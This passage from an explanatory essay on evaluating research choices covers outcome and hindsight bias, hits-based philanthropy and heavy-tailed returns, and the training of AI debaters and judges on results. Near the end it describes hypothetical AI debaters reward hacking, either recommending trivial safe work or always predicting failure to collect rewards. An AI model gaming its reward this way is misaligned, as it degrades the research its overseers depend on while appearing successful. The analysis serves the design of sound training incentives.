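The pessimistic model is therefore optimal, because it makes the direction less likely to succeed, and a likely failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. If funding raised the chance of success to 0.9, the average error would be 0.09 and the optimistic forecast would be optimal. In both cases, rewarding the forecaster for accuracy favours the forecast that makes the outcome more predictable, whether or not the laboratory wants that outcome.

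The usual way to reach a stable model is to retrain on the newest data until the model stops changing. Miller and colleagues (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can still perform badly. In one of their examples, methods that look for a stable model end up at the one with the highest performative risk. A laboratory that retrains its adviser every year on its own results could likewise be wrongly reassured when the advice stops changing.

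A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an alarming disease forecast that leads to public health measures, which reduce the spread and make the forecast look wrong. Something similar could happen in research if a warning that a direction lacks a crucial instrument prompted someone to build one.

### When attention makes the work worse

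Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that attention can lower the quality of research, whereas the account so far assumes that it helps. Their evidence covers only the structural biologists whose races they had studied before. They estimated each protein's potential from facts that scientists knew before starting, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated potential with proteins at the 10th.

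Teams were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race over the high-potential proteins. They also finished these more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality here covers how well a structure fits the experimental data and how fine a detail the experiment could detect, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the topic.

Important proteins might simply be harder to work out. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups whose mission was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. As potential rose, quality declined less in these groups than in others, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment, researchers in several fields said they would work faster and do fewer checks on a project described as more competitive.

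This is evidence against the idea that popular directions do well because popularity improves the work, but the conclusion depends on how success is measured. A popular protein still got its structure sooner, and important structures attract citations even when they are rough. Later teams also made up most of the lost quality, although improving a structure usually required a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost billions of dollars since 1971. So a funder might see its endorsement confirmed if it counted discoveries or citations, but would see the opposite if it examined the quality of the first structures.

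### When the verdict pays for the research

Suppose a laboratory acts on debates. Alice argues for direction A, Bob argues for direction B, and whichever side wins gets the budget. Both directions succeed with probability 0.5 with the budget and 0.2 without it, and independently of each other. The laboratory doesn't want to reward mere persuasion, so it waits several years and rewards the debater whose direction succeeded if the other one failed. If Alice won the debate, the probabilities are

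only A succeeds: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

only B succeeds: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

and the remaining half of the time there is no reward, because both succeed or both fail. Whenever there is a reward, then, it goes to the winner of the debate four times out of five, although the directions are equally good. The laboratory has waited years for what is largely a noisy copy of the judge's verdict.

The reward can also favour a debater who persuades the judge to choose the worse direction. Suppose that B is the better direction, with a success probability of 0.7 with the budget and 0.3 without it. If Alice nevertheless persuades the judge to fund A, only A succeeds 35 per cent of the time and only B succeeds 15 per cent of the time, so Alice gets 70 per cent of the rewards.

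The judge can go astray in the same way if the laboratory retrains it on results. Suppose that each debate sets a direction that needs a lot of computing against one that needs very little, that the two kinds are equally good, and that the judge begins with a slight preference for the first kind and picks it 60 per cent of the time. The overall success rates are then

heavy computing: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38

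light computing: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

A judge that learns only from these rates will come to prefer heavy computing more strongly. Once it always picks heavy computing, the rates are 50 per cent for heavy and 20 per cent for light, and further retraining will confirm the preference. If it had begun by picking light computing 60 per cent of the time, it would have ended up with the opposite preference on equally good evidence.

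Automated research systems already allocate resources like this on a scale of hours. They try several ideas, write a program for each and spend more computing on whichever scores best. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how far a winning program's score reflects the idea behind it. They had AI agents write many independent programs from a fixed description of each idea, then compared the winning program with fresh programs for the same idea. In one set-up, the winners beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points of accuracy, while the fresh programs beat it by only 0.10. In the other, the figures were 0.80 and 0.35.

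Most of the apparent merit in the first case therefore came from one lucky program. The effect varied widely between tasks, though. It was only about 0.03 points on the median task, and a few tasks contributed much of the average. Ning and colleagues also used small classification problems, which are very different from research agendas. But a system that gives the early leader more computing will improve that idea more than its rivals, and that idea's later results will make the lucky start look like foresight.

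A laboratory can undo some of this by recording what each direction received. In the retraining example, heavy and light computing both succeed 50 per cent of the time when funded, so a judge that compared funded directions only with other funded directions would find no difference between the two approaches. It would be harder to record which direction attracted the best people or already had good software. Once the judge always picks heavy computing, there are no funded light-computing directions left to compare, unless the laboratory sometimes allocates a budget at random.

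## Does a good result show a good decision?

A laboratory that distrusts raw results could ask an experienced researcher to grade a past choice of research direction, allowing for money, rivals and luck. But she would usually know how the direction turned out, and that knowledge tends to raise or lower her grade even when it shouldn't. This effect is called outcome bias.

### One operation, two endings

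Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in another. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information both times.

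Over all seven pairs of cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points to the rating. That may understate the effect, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, but they had still rated the successes higher.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they were told, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. So people also rate a decision lower when the rejected option would have turned out better.

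In the last experiment, students imagined a classmate betting for both of them, with $20 each for drawing a red card. She drew first from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary deck. Switching decks makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck contains a lot of red. The classmate therefore made the better decision when she lost both draws than when she won both. Yet when she won both, 13 students became more willing to let her choose for them again and one became less willing. When she lost both, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

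Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a harsher test, in which the risk of death was 8 per cent in the version that ended well and 2 per cent in the version that ended badly. People gave the lower rating to the decision with the 2 per cent risk, although it was the better one.

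| Study and decision-maker | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, physician | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Psychologists often divide such a difference by the typical spread of the ratings and call the result d. Aiyer and colleagues found a d of 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. The two studies had different designs, so these figures are hard to compare. Participants also had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before they rated anything, which may have inflated the effect. Nobody rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell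 whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

Only 44 people in the new study said that the outcome should not count. They showed the bias too (1.71 against 0.96, d = 0.64), though the group is small. Most of the others, unlike the students in 1988, thought that the outcome should count. They were counting it more on purpose than by mistake, so a reminder to be fair would probably not change that.

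Some of them may have understood the word "decision" differently. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) point out in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that people say it was a good decision to order the fish when the fish turns out to be delicious. For the same reason, a laboratory that asks its graders whether a past choice was "good" might get an answer about the result.

### Misremembering the odds

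Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once you know it. Suppose a research direction with a 10 per cent chance of success succeeds. A grader with hindsight bias thinks its chance was more like 30 per cent. A grader with outcome bias may agree that the chance was 10 per cent but still think better of the choice because it worked. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their cases to study outcome bias separately from hindsight bias.

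The standard demonstration of hindsight bias is Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment. He gave people a scenario and asked how likely various endings were. He told some of them the real ending and asked what someone who didn't know it would have said. They gave that ending a higher probability than people who really didn't know. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people and a d of 0.60. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the effect, and Seda's team concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The evidence for hindsight bias, at least in this form, is therefore weaker than the evidence for outcome bias.

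*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment that is closer to grading research. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff had people read about the designs of scientific experiments. Those who also saw the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to replicate, than those who considered the same results hypothetically. Chen's team replicated this finding as well.

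Blank and colleagues found little evidence that hindsight bias produces outcome bias. It could do so if a grader came to believe that a disaster was likely all along and therefore blamed whoever risked it. About two weeks after the 2012 London Olympics, the researchers asked 282 people in Britain and Germany to rate how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that was, and how good the International Olympic Committee's decision to choose London had been, all on four-point scales. With foreseeability held constant, each extra point for the Games went with about 0.6 points more for the decision. Thinking a good outcome more foreseeable had a smaller separate effect (0.15 in Britain and 0.23 in Germany). The outcome's indirect effect through foreseeability was 0.04 in Britain and 0.03 in Germany, neither distinguishable from zero.

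So seeing success as inevitable apparently did not make people rate the decision more highly. This is a fairly weak test, because everyone knew how the Games had gone, and someone fond of London might rate both the Games and the decision highly for that reason alone. Blank and colleagues expect the answer to vary from case to case.

### When the result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. According to Baron and Hershey, the outcome adds nothing to a grader's assessment if she knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, but it is a clue to anything the decision-maker knew and she doesn't. For example, a head of research may have seen unpublished data, and a success makes it somewhat more likely that the data were encouraging. Outcomes are also more useful when decision-makers have a reason to mislead the grader about what they knew.

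Results can also improve later decisions. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to draw from it again, but we learn nothing by drawing one from an ordinary deck and putting it back.

How much should a single success count? Suppose that one in five heads of research is skilled, that the directions a skilled head picks succeed 15 per cent of the time, and that everyone else's succeed 10 per cent of the time. A grader who knows nothing else about a particular head, and then learns that her direction succeeded, should use Bayes' rule:

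P(skilled | success) = (0.2 × 0.15) ÷ (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 0.27

The success should raise the grader's estimate of the probability that this head is skilled from 20 per cent to 27 per cent, so the head is still probably not skilled. If funding adds 30 percentage points to every chosen direction's chance of success, the two success rates become 45 and 40 per cent, and one success raises the estimate only to 22 per cent.

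A success can even count against her. In the earlier example, the long shot A (a 10 per cent chance of success) was a better choice than the safer B (60 per cent). Suppose that skilled heads pick A and the rest pick B. If the grader learns only that the direction succeeded, then

P(skilled | success) = (0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.60) = 0.04

and her estimate should fall from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, because most good bets of this kind fail. If she also learned the size of the success, she would know at once which direction it was.

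### Grading the arguments for the winner

Suppose a laboratory trains debaters on historical choices and asks experts to grade the arguments on each side. In a debate set in 1995, Alice argues that a vaccine company should invest in mRNA, and Bob replies with real technical problems that researchers knew about at the time. A grader who has had an mRNA vaccine will struggle to give Bob's objections the weight they deserved then, and Alice's hope that somebody would overcome those problems will look like insight.

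Baron and Hershey found some direct evidence that a decision's outcome changes how strong the arguments for it seem. They asked 41 students to rate medical decisions and the importance of the arguments for and against each one. When a physician's choice to operate turned out well, the students gave more weight to the arguments for operating, relative to those against, than when it turned out badly. But this shift didn't appear when the patient had made the choice, or in decisions about diagnostic tests, and Baron and Hershey couldn't explain why. A change in the perceived strength of the arguments therefore explains only part of the outcome's effect on how people rate decisions.

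Experienced scientists also show outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues describe a trial in which Emerson and colleagues sent journal reviewers one of two fabricated manuscripts that differed only in whether the reported result was positive or null. Reviewers recommended the positive version for publication more often.

This makes expert grades given in hindsight less useful than they look. The laboratory wanted them because outcomes are a noisy measure of decision quality, but if the grades follow the outcomes, they partly repeat the same information. The roulette experiment suggests that outcomes also influence how people grade decisions to reject a direction. If Bob talks the laboratory out of direction A and a rival later succeeds with it, graders will probably think less of his argument, even if it was sound.

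### Language models as graders

Using a language model as the grader doesn't obviously help. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* (2023) reports that models tended to exaggerate effects that psychologists had found in people. According to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), one of these was the effect of hindsight, which changed the models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than people's. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

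Model judges may also overlook bad reasoning that leads to a correct result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this bias as "fallacy oversight". Its example is an answer that correctly states that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but for the invalid reason that 3.8 has fewer digits. A judge with this bias could reward a bad argument for a research agenda that went on to succeed.

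Nakayashiki's own experiment is the most informative on current models, although it measures choices instead of grades. It covered 11 models and 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one tool worked 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. The experiment then went as follows:

1. A model read an account of one further run, in which an agent had used one of the tools and succeeded or failed.
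2. It wrote a lesson from that run for future use.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

After the better tool had failed by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time if they read the lesson drawn from that failure, and 0.4 per cent of the time if they read an irrelevant note instead. The lesson added no new evidence about the tools, because the models could see the log and the failure in both cases. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect (0.4 per cent against 0.3).

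Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log didn't include the fact that failures were independent, so a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken. Most of the effect came from those tasks. The models also differed: Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 per cent of the time after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A laboratory would therefore have to test the particular model it planned to use. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes a suitable design, in which a model gives a probability before seeing the outcome and then makes the same forecast afterwards, both with and without an instruction to set the outcome aside.

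### Keeping the result out of the grade

Telling graders to ignore the outcome is easy, but the outcome influenced students in the 1988 study even though they already believed they should ignore it. Hiding the outcome is more reliable, and journals already do this when they accept registered reports.

Hiding the outcome from a grader removes legitimate evidence about the decision as well as unfair influence. For example, she can't infer from a collapse that the head of research had ignored a warning. It is also hard to find an expert on neural networks who doesn't know that they worked. *HindsightBench* (2026) notes that a model may know the outcome from its training data even after researchers remove the names. The remaining option is to collect the grade before the outcome exists, but a persuasive argument can win that immediate verdict whether or not it is sound.

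Another remedy is to write down the reasons and probabilities when making the decision. This works well against hindsight bias, because a grader can't misremember a 10 per cent chance as 30 per cent if the figure is on file. The record also gives her much of what the decision-maker knew, so she has less need to infer it from the outcome. It does much less against outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's students had the odds in front of them and still judged decisions partly by their outcomes. The record may also leave out what a head of research can't put into words, such as a hunch about a colleague's ability. And a head of research who expects to be held to the record may prefer a direction that is easy to defend on paper.

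Graders can also explain how the result could have been different. Slovic and Fischhoff found that this reduced hindsight bias about experiments but didn't remove it. Munnich and colleagues had 112 online workers and 166 psychology students explain how each of four studies could have produced a different result, and found little hindsight bias afterwards. However, everyone did the exercise, so the bias might have been just as small without it.

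Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and colleagues on a war between the British and the Gurkhas. People asked for two thoughts about a different outcome considered it more likely, while those asked for ten considered it less likely, apparently because they struggled to think of ten. A language model can produce ten in seconds, so it may not respond the same way. Considering alternatives can also make graders too lenient, because some failures really were foreseeable, and an imaginative grader can invent a near miss for any of them.

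Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. This lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. The other replaced separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one that allowed the model to conclude that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1 per cent. But in these tests, the failure never meant that the tool had become less reliable. A model that has learned to ignore single failures might be slow to detect when a tool, or a research direction, has stopped working.

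A laboratory could keep some of the fair evidence from outcomes by grading each decision twice. The grader would commit to a grade before learning the outcome. She could change it afterwards only by naming something the decision-maker knew at the time and she did not. An inventive grader might claim to find such a fact every time, so someone would have to check each claim against the original record.

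## What does failure show when most good bets fail?

Even a grader with no outcome bias learns little when a long shot fails, because good long shots usually fail too. Suppose that half of the ambitious proposals a laboratory receives are good bets with a 10 per cent chance of success, and the other half are poor bets with a 1 per cent chance. A grader who can't tell which kind a project was, and then learns that it failed, should calculate

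P(good bet | failure) = (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

Her estimate falls only from 50 to 48 per cent. A success would have raised it to 91 per cent, but nine out of ten good bets fail.

### A funder that expects to fail

Holden Karnofsky defended this kind of bet in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run. He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths in expectation. He was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if a success would be large enough. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy works this way, with a few enormous successes, or hits, making up for many failures.

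Karnofsky's evidence was a set of historical cases, which he chose for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession, with no way of predicting whether it would work. A portfolio with one such success and many failures would probably still have achieved a lot per dollar.

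Survivorship bias may affect these examples. Karnofsky acknowledges this in a footnote, but points out that he didn't pick them from a huge list, since these donors were probably already among the most prominent in their fields. That helps somewhat, but we still don't know how many failures there were for each success. Someone else might also have paid for the pill a few years later, in which case McCormick's counterfactual impact was much smaller than the pill's.

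Karnofsky thought a funder looking for hits had to give up some common safeguards. It couldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because ideas that have both usually have funding already. It also couldn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, since staff might then avoid good ideas that were hard to explain. He conceded that outsiders would often think such a funder overconfident and badly informed, and that they would sometimes be right.

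Two years later, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) described what Open Philanthropy had learned from following up its grants. Staff called grantees about every six months and recorded whether the grant was going better or worse than expected, whether they had learned anything about grant-making from it, and whether it had made the world better or worse. Davis found that clear results were the exception. Many grantees did roughly what they had promised, and nobody could tell whether it had mattered. Davis saw no need to change the funder's approach when a grant with a 50 per cent chance of working didn't work.

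Some results that first looked clear were less so. One programme aimed to bring 150 Haitian farmers to the United States for seasonal work but brought only 58, so Open Philanthropy didn't renew the grant. Two of the participating farms then secured 59 more visas without the grant. In another case, $3 million of grants paid for most of a campaign in which over 200 companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Davis noted that much or all of this success might have been inevitable after the first few promises, which came before the grants.

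The funder now operates as Coefficient Giving, and it still accepts a high risk of failure. Its *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the two $1 million grants as an example but warns that estimates of a long shot's value are more often too high than too low, which can be a reason to choose the safer option. Staff forecast each grant's odds, track those forecasts, and don't fund a project unless they're sure what success would look like. The funder's hits include early support for David Baker's work on designing proteins with AI, which helped earn him a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also names disappointments, such as research on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives.

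### Why small portfolios mislead

Returns are heavy-tailed when very large values are uncommon but still common enough to make up much of the total. Statisticians often use the Pareto distribution as a model. As a made-up example, let the value X of a research direction follow

P(X > x) = x^(−1.2), for x of at least 1

A value ten times as large is then only about 16 times as rare. The expected value is 6, but half of all directions are worth less than 1.8, and the top 1 per cent produce 46 per cent of the total value.

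A portfolio of 20 directions has an 82 per cent chance of containing none from that top 1 per cent (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Directions in a portfolio with none are worth about 3.2 on average, roughly half the true expected value. If the portfolio contains exactly one, the average is about 17, nearly three times the true value. A funder that judges the strategy by its own 20 results will therefore usually underrate it, and will occasionally overrate it by a wide margin.

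Venture capital seems to follow a similar pattern. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) notes that a handful of very successful companies account for most of the industry's profits. Investors may be able to recognise the companies with little potential, but they have very limited ability to pick the biggest winners from the rest. They do eventually learn how much money each company was worth, while a funder of basic research may never learn what a project was worth.

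### One choice, then twenty

The earlier example of two directions is a mild case, because A's successes are all the same size. A has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100 units and B has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10, so A has the higher expected value (10 against 6). But if the outcomes are independent, someone who labelled the better choice by comparing results would pick B 54 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.60), A 10 per cent of the time, and neither in the 36 per cent of cases where both fail.

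Repeating the choice helps, but slowly. Suppose that one laboratory always chooses A and another always chooses B, and each makes 20 such choices. The expected totals are 200 and 120. To find how often the first laboratory comes out ahead, we can go through the number of times that A succeeds:

| Successes for A | Probability | Total for A | Chance that B's total is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
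| 1 | 0.270 | 100 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.285 | 200 | almost 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.323 | at least 300 | 1 |

With one success, A wins only if B succeeds fewer than ten times out of 20, which happens 12.8 per cent of the time. With two, A wins unless B succeeds all 20 times. Multiplying each probability by the chance in the last column and adding up gives

0.270 × 0.128 + 0.285 + 0.323 ≈ 0.64

The laboratory with the better policy therefore has the higher total only about 64 per cent of the time. It ties about 3 per cent of the time and loses about 33 per cent. If the laboratory made one choice a year and each took five years to resolve, collecting this much evidence would take 24 years.

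It is also generous to assume that the projects are independent. All 20 long shots might depend on the same thing, such as cheaper computing, and so succeed or fail together. If the 20 safer projects were linked in the same way, the comparison would be no more informative than a single choice, and A would win only 10 per cent of the time.

### What tolerance does to researchers

The best evidence that tolerating failure produces more hits comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the private Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on standard NIH grants. The institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets scientists change direction. The NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little forgiveness for failure at renewal. The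 study gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the Howard Hughes ones, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored more new topics, but they also had more flops. This combination suggests that they took bigger risks, because better scientists with better equipment should have more hits and fewer flops. The evidence isn't conclusive, since scientists who publish more will also have more of both. An appointment also brings prestige and money, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerance.

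Longer funding alone may not be enough. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that, on average, longer grants had no significant effect on researchers' willingness to take risks. But when the grant was about 2.7 times as long, the effect was about ten percentage points larger for tenured professors than for others. A plausible reason is that tenured professors are less likely to lose their jobs over a failed project.

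### Do funders penalise risk?

Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015 to see which grants the agency renewed. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, adjusting for differences between scientists, grants and institutions.

| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Results ranged from very highly to very rarely cited | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
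| Papers disrupted earlier work | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| The scientist moved away from earlier topics | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| The topic differed from what others in the field studied | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

The four measures have different flaws, so their agreement is fairly persuasive. But the data include only successful applications, and some of these scientists may not have applied for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty is probably excessive, partly because papers from risky grants that did get renewed were generally cited more in patents than papers from safer ones. This is only suggestive, because comparing the two groups' averages doesn't show whether the risky grants that narrowly missed renewal were better than the safe ones that narrowly got it.

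They found that novel work, unlike risky work, was more likely to be renewed. This seems to conflict with an experiment described in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), in which randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The results may differ because a renewal panel can see what a novel project has already produced. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that applicants with a record of risky publications were less likely to win European Research Council grants, even if they also had highly cited papers.

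Individual evaluators seem to contribute to this caution. *Peer review* (2022) gave reviewers mock comments on proposals and found that the risks predicted their scores more strongly than the strengths did. In *The Risk of Caution* (2020), by Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 191 business and finance students chose among imaginary projects, each with scores from seven reviewers. The instructions explained that more disagreement among reviewers meant more variable results, both good and bad. The best-scoring tenth of students won $100 and the best quarter won $25, with no penalty for finishing last, so every student should have preferred variable projects. But when two projects had the same average score, students chose the less variable one 75 per cent of the time. Displaying the variance made them even more cautious.

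This doesn't mean funders should trust whoever is most enthusiastic. Some funders have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea on 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference. Choosing papers with one unusually keen reviewer worked about as well as a lottery. Choosing those with the highest average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points in later citations. However, a percentile gives a paper that transforms its field barely more credit than one that is merely very popular, so this is a poor test of whether golden tickets find hits.

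Ordinary panels may not be good at finding hits either. Wang describes a study of 6,873 grants for heart, lung and blood research. When one grant led to a paper in the top tenth for citations and another didn't, the panel had ranked the more successful grant higher about 52 per cent of the time. The study included only funded grants, so it may understate how well panels reject hopeless proposals.

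### An excuse for any failure?

A funder that describes itself as hits-based can explain away any failure. It can say that most grants were expected to fail or, after ten years without a hit, that hits are rare. A careless funder could say the same. Similarly, Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that a failed risky project and a bad idea may look alike afterwards, because neither produced a publication, patent or product.

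Karnofsky had set a stricter standard in an earlier post on accountability, when the funder was still part of GiveWell. He was willing to accept failure, but thought it very important to be able to recognise it, document it, discuss it in public and learn from it. By 2018 Davis no longer planned to conduct or publish such detailed reviews of individual grants. Her reasons were good, but the change left outsiders with less to check. A reader of *effective altruism is selfrecommending*, a critical post about this circle of funders, looked for the track record of some related donor funds after a year and found only lists of grants and dollar amounts.

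One way to learn from failures is to write down probabilities in advance. Suppose a funder gives each of 20 independent grants a 30 per cent chance of success and all of them fail. If that estimate were right, this would happen in only about one in 1,250 such portfolios, so the funder was almost certainly overconfident. But if the chance of success were 10 per cent, all 20 would fail 12 per cent of the time, and at 1 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. A funder can therefore avoid being shown wrong by stating tiny probabilities and justifying the grants with enormous payoffs, which nobody can check unless one occurs. This is harder to do with forecasts of nearer goals, such as a working prototype within two years.

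Those nearer goals can also serve as stopping rules. A funder might back 100 long shots, ten of which would eventually succeed. Each costs $1 million in its first year and another $4 million after that, so seeing them all through costs $500 million, or $50 million per success. If a test after the first year stopped 60 of the 90 projects that would fail and, by mistake, two of the ten that would succeed, the funder would spend $252 million and get eight successes, at $31.5 million each. But a strict rule might have ended work on mRNA vaccines in the 1990s.

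Counting hits across the whole portfolio is a more direct check. Suppose a funder is equally likely to make only good bets or only poor ones, as defined at the start. After 20 failures in a row, the chance that it makes good bets falls from 50 to 13 per cent. Exactly one hit in 20 would instead raise it to 62 per cent, and exactly two would raise it to 95. So a long run of failures counts against a funder, but one famous success is weaker evidence than it looks, because 20 poor bets will produce at least one hit 18 per cent of the time.

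Reviewers can also examine the reasoning behind each bet. Karnofsky distinguished a hits-based approach from arrogance by whether people admit their uncertainty, work hard to understand the case against their ideas, and behave honestly. Reviewers can check whether staff knew about rival teams, considered the worst plausible outcome, and had an answer to the main objections. They should do this for hits as well as failures, since careless reasoning can still produce a hit. Preferably, they should do it before they know which bets succeeded.

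These checks reasonably answer the charge when a funder makes dozens of bets, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. They are much less convincing for a laboratory that makes one enormous bet every few years and puts its chance of success at 1 per cent. Judging that bet depends almost entirely on the review of the reasoning.

### What a success-or-failure reward teaches

In the original form of debate, each debater chooses which answer to defend. Suppose the laboratory funds whatever Alice recommends, and rewards her with 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Her expected reward is 0.10 for recommending A and 0.60 for recommending B. She will learn to recommend B, even if a success for A were worth a million units, because her reward doesn't depend on the size of a success. Her expected reward would be higher still if she recommended something that can hardly fail, such as a small extension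 of last year's work. That would be reward hacking, since her reward would rise while the laboratory's research got worse.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, show how a similar problem arises among people. In their mathematical model, a scientist chooses how hard to work and how much risk to take, and the scientific community sees only the result. A failed project might mean that the scientist took a worthwhile risk or that she was lazy. To encourage hard work, the community has to give failure a low reward, which also discourages risk. It could offset this by rewarding major discoveries very generously, but scientists' livelihoods would then be so uncertain that they would be worse off.

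An AI debater has no livelihood to protect, so a laboratory could make its reward proportional to the value of the result. Alice's expected reward would then be 10 for A and 6 for B, and on average she would learn to prefer A. Similarly, *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) found that selection in simulated scientific communities was more likely to favour risk-taking when risky successes earned larger payoffs.

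But this reward is very noisy. If training compared 20 recommendations of each kind, the results would favour B about a third of the time, as in the calculation for the two laboratories. Capping the reward would stop one huge result from dominating training, but any cap below 60 units would make Alice go back to recommending B. With a cap of 20, for example, A's expected reward would fall to 0.10 × 20 = 2 while B's stayed at 6.

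Bob could learn an equally bad habit from arguing against long shots. If training rewards him whenever a direction he opposed fails, he can tell every judge that the direction will probably fail. He will be right 99 per cent of the time about the poor bets and 90 per cent about the good ones, so he has little reason to find out which kind he is opposing.

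## How many resolved decisions would it take to validate judgment?

Tracking many decisions would eventually show whether a debater like Bob can tell good bets from poor ones, but over a few decisions luck can easily hide skill or look like it. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two research directions 60 per cent of the time, and we always learn the right answer. She will get about 12 of 20 choices right, but someone tossing a coin will get at least 12 right a quarter of the time.

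### What statistical power means

To guard against luck, we can set a stricter pass mark. Researchers conventionally set it so that a coin-tosser would score at least that far from the average, in either direction, no more than 5 per cent of the time (a two-sided 5% test). With 20 choices, the pass mark is 15. The adviser reaches it only 13 per cent of the time, so the test would usually miss her skill. That 13 per cent is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent.

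Power rises with the number of choices, because luck averages out. If the adviser's true accuracy is p, the number of independent choices needed for 80 per cent power is about

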